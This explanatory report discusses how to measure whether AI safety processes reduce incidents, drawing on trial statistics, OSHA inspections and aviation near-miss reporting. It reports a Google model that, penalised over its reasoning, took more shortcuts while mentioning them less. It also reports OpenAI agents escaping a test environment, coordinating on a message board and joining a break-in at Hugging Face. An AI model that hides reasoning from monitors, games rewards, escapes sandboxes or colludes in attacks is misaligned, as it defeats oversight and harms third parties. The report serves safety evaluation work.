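Anyone who judged the penalty by what the model wrote would have called it a success. Suppose that 26 per cent more signs of shortcuts meant 26 per cent more shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would have been 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A monitor that reads the reasoning would probably miss the unmentioned ones.

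Google also had a similar run for comparison, in which it did not grade the reasoning. In that run, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, though this is one small run and neither the model nor the training was part of a released product. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

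The outcome therefore has to be something the procedure does not act on directly. Researchers who study workplace safety in the United States learned this from the injury logs that companies must keep for OSHA, the federal safety regulator. When inspectors find gaps in a log, they order the company to fill them in, so recorded injuries rise even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them heavily for poor records.

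A new AI safety process that includes better monitoring can increase the number of recorded incidents even as it reduces the number that occur. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and detects 30 of them. A new process halves the number of incidents to 50 and raises the detection rate to 80 per cent, so the company now records 40, a third more than before.

Outside reviewers could avoid this by reading a random sample of sessions from both groups with the same method, without knowing which sessions had the new process. They would also need a definition of an incident written before the trial. Otherwise a company could decide afterwards that an agent's visit to a forbidden website was harmless in one group and serious in the other.

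### How many sessions a test needs

Raw counts rise with use, so the outcome should be a rate, such as incidents per session or per hour of agent work. Suppose one session in 10,000 ends in an incident, and a new process would halve that. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial needs this many sessions in each group:

7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

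Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.960 + 0.842, the bell-curve values for that significance level and that chance of detection. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005, the formula gives about 470,000 sessions per group. The table gives the sessions needed for other rates, and for a process that cuts risk by only 9 per cent, about as much as workplace inspections did in California.

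| Incident rate without the process | Sessions per group if the process halves it | Sessions per group if the process cuts it by 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 185,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 18.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 1.85 billion |

A trial of a process that halves the risk of an incident has to record about 70 incidents, roughly 47 without the process and 24 with it, however rare incidents are. For a product with a million sessions a day, that would take a day if one session in 10,000 went wrong and three months if one in a million did. The company might well have a new model by then. Detecting a 9 per cent cut in risk at the lower rate would take ten years.

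The formula assumes that incidents are independent, which they often are not. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they shared a message board, so researchers should probably count them as one incident. Ordinary sessions are correlated too, because one user may repeat the same risky request. If a trial assigns whole users to one group or the other, and each user has 100 sessions with a correlation of 0.02 between them, the trial needs about three times as many sessions as the formula gives (1 + 99 × 0.02).

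A company with no incidents can still estimate an upper limit on its incident rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n sessions without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Ten thousand sessions without an incident therefore show only that the rate is probably below one in 3,300. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, a company needs about three million such sessions. Two processes could both have no incidents over 10,000 sessions even if one were a hundred times riskier than the other.

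### Designs for the comparison

Some safeguards act within a single session, such as a filter on dangerous requests or a monitor that can stop an agent. A company can test these by randomly choosing which sessions get the safeguard. Both groups of sessions then use the same model in the same week, so model capability cannot explain a difference in their outcomes.

The groups don't have to be equal. If the company held only 5 per cent of sessions back from the new process, it would need about 6.4 million sessions to detect a halving from one in 10,000, compared with 940,000 for an even split. At a million sessions a day, the trial would last a week instead of a day, but only about 320,000 sessions would go without the new process, compared with 470,000.

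Randomizing individual sessions does not work for processes that apply to a whole team, such as a rule that someone outside the team must approve each test environment. The company can instead introduce the rule to one group of teams at a time, in random order. In the invented example below, the models become riskier every quarter and the rule halves the risk. The figures are incidents per 100,000 sessions.

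| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that start in quarter 2 | 10 | 8 (with rule) | 12 (with rule) | 16 (with rule) |
| Teams that start in quarter 3 | 10 | 16 | 12 (with rule) | 16 (with rule) |
| Teams that start in quarter 4 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 16 (with rule) |

Managers who looked only at the first group would see incidents rise by 60 per cent in a year and might drop the rule. Comparing groups within quarter 2 or quarter 3 correctly shows that the rule halves incidents. Every team eventually gets the rule, so this design is easier to accept than one with a permanent control group, for which the Software Engineering Institute found few volunteers.

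The order in which groups start following the rule has to be random because keen teams would otherwise go first. The study also needs enough groups. Three groups can start in only six orders, so even a perfect result would come up by chance one time in six. Six groups have 720 possible orders. Teams that share servers or staff may also pick up the rule early from their neighbours, which would make it look less effective than it is.

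Testing review processes with planted faults needs far less data. A company could leave a test environment connected to the internet, include a task that no agent can solve or hide a flaw in some code, and then see which processes find the fault. If one process finds 60 per cent of planted faults and another 80 per cent, about 80 faults for each process are enough to detect the difference reliably.

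Planted faults also help estimate how many real faults reviewers miss. If reviewers find 80 of 100 planted faults and 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real faults, of which about 10 remain. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful. People can plant only the faults they can think of, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a combination of flaws that nobody at the company knew about.

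A company could test its staff in the same way. OpenAI's new rules tell staff to pause the most serious cases unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company could send false alerts at random times to measure how often staff follow this rule, though too many might lead staff to treat real alerts as drills.

### When near misses can stand in for catastrophes

Catastrophes are too rare for any of these designs to measure directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's estimates of severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as highly uncertain for lack of historical and empirical data. Near misses, which could have led to severe harm but did not, are more common. One example is an agent that leaves its test environment and is caught before it does any damage.

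A fall in near misses is good evidence of a lower risk of catastrophe only if the near misses are of a kind that could lead to the catastrophe. A process that stops agents from deleting the wrong files could halve a company's count of near misses without making a deliberate break-in any less likely. The chance that a near miss turns into something worse must stay about the same. That is plausible for one model over a few weeks, but not across several generations of models, because a more capable agent can do more damage once it has escaped. The process must also not change the share of near misses that people notice or report.

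If these conditions hold, a company can estimate a risk that it could never observe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. Suppose agents leave their test environment in one run in 1,000, a monitor misses one escape in 20, and a second barrier, such as a block on stolen credentials, fails one time in 10. Then one run in 200,000 would escape and get past both the monitor and the second barrier. Each of the three rates is high enough to measure.

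But a model good enough to escape is probably also better than most at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor and the second barrier each failed half the time against such models, the figure would be one run in 4,000, fifty times as high. The company should therefore test each barrier on agents that have already got past the previous one.

### Random inspections in California

Safety inspections of American workplaces are a useful model for a process imposed from outside. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) points out that inspectors often visit places with recent accidents or complaints, so comparing inspected workplaces with others makes inspections look less effective than they are. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection can make inspections look more effective than they are, because injuries usually fall back after a spike whether or not an inspector comes.

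AI developers that tighten their rules after a bad month have the same problem. If a company averages four serious incidents a month, chance alone will produce eight or more in about one month out of 20. The expected number for the next month is still four, so a rule introduced in between will seem to have at least halved the number of incidents.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were not inspected. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own logs, because an inspection gives a firm no new reason to change how it records claims. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost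 of injury claims by 26 per cent, with no detectable effect on jobs, sales or the firms' survival. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, added that the fall in injuries seemed to last at least five years.

The study was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers knew which firms the lottery had selected but not which had entered and lost, so they chose comparison firms by industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they inspected. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate in its review.

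A later study of a federal inspection programme used a proper lottery among 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces, and the researchers published their analysis plan in advance. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years (p = 0.07). Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, calls this "highly suggestive" but not yet strong evidence.

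The lottery did not fully control who was inspected. About 80 per cent of the chosen workplaces had an inspection, and so did 24 per cent of the others within three years. Dividing the 3 per cent effect by the 56-percentage-point gap suggests that an actual inspection cuts serious injuries by about 5 per cent. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a different analysis of the programme by the same three researchers, estimated the effect at 9 per cent over five years. The estimates differ in period and method, and researchers who had not committed to one in advance could have chosen the one they preferred.

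Inspections prevent fewer than one in ten serious injuries, even by the largest of these estimates. They help on average, but they don't come close to determining whether workers get hurt.

There are too few leading AI developers to randomly assign inspections between companies. A regulator could instead randomly choose test environments or training runs within each company, and send inspectors to check whether staff had followed the company's written procedures. The data would help the regulator decide where to inspect next. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would do the most good. Comparing inspected and uninspected teams would miss any extra care that uninspected teams took in case they were next.

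### Confidential reports in aviation

Near misses are useful only if people report them. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 two months later, but United shared it only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a safety reporting scheme in 1975. It received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union said the regulator could not receive the information itself. The FAA therefore asked NASA to run the scheme, because NASA had no power to regulate airlines or punish pilots, as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976.

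To encourage reporting, the FAA will not fine pilots and others or suspend their licences for breaking a rule if they report it to NASA within ten days, the violation was not deliberate, and they have had no violations in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA's analysts screen each report within five working days, remove anything that identifies the person and destroy the original. They can also alert whoever can fix the problem. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread.

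By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA (2017) says the system focuses on precursors to the most severe events.

These reports are good for finding hazards but poor for measuring them. The FAA warns against generally using voluntary reports to estimate trends, because they cover only some events. The number of reports grew from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 a month in 2023, without a matching rise in the danger of flying. A similar scheme for AI could reveal a new kind of failure early, but could not show whether a safety process had made failures rarer.

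At OpenAI, for example, staff saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May 2026, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Under rules like the FAA's, an employee would have had ten days to report the board in return for protection, and other developers could have heard about it in June. The break-in itself would have been more like an accident, which the FAA's protection does not cover.

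### What governments ask developers to report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so providers do not have to report most near misses under this rule.

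The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires a first report within two days of serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death and fifteen days of other serious harm. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as a cybersecurity breach, but the message board in May probably would not. Signatories also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work.

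Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, addressed precursors in a declaration they signed in Paris on 9 November 2026, better known as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". But they set no deadline and do not say who would receive the information, according to the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They promise only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

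The signatories made a firmer commitment on testing, agreeing to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. That could make results from different companies comparable. Reports of individual incidents are not comparable unless companies also publish how many sessions they ran, on which model and under which version of their safety process. Without that information, a regulator could not calculate an incident rate even if it promptly received a report of every serious incident in Europe.

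### Time, secrecy and obvious safeguards

Developers can run some trials without much delay, although a new model will arrive before trials can measure rare outcomes or small effects. A test with planted faults may take only days, and introducing a rule to teams in stages adds little time, since large companies often do this anyway. Keeping a small random share of sessions on the older process would also give a fresh estimate for each new model.

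Secrecy is a harder problem because details of a company's models and safeguards can help attackers or competitors. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment for this reason. Companies could publish the ratio of two incident rates, with its confidence interval, without revealing how many sessions they ran. An outside body could check the ratio against the full records.

Removing names from near-miss reports works in aviation but would protect AI developers much less. A pilot is hard to identify from such a report because there are thousands of flights a day. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a description of the model or the test could reveal the company. Lawsuits like California's against OpenAI also give companies a reason to write less down, so a reporting scheme would need legal protection for prompt reports of near misses.

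Some safeguards do not need a trial because the mechanism is simple, the effect is large and the safeguard costs little. For example, a test environment with no physical connection to the internet cannot be used to attack a website. Withholding such a safeguard from a control group would also be hard to defend. Staff may not apply it every time, but regular checks can detect that without a control group.

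Few safeguards are that simple, though. OpenAI had validated its test environment before agents escaped from it, and the surgical checklist had no significant effect on deaths in Ontario. When Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts during training, the model took them more often and mentioned them less.
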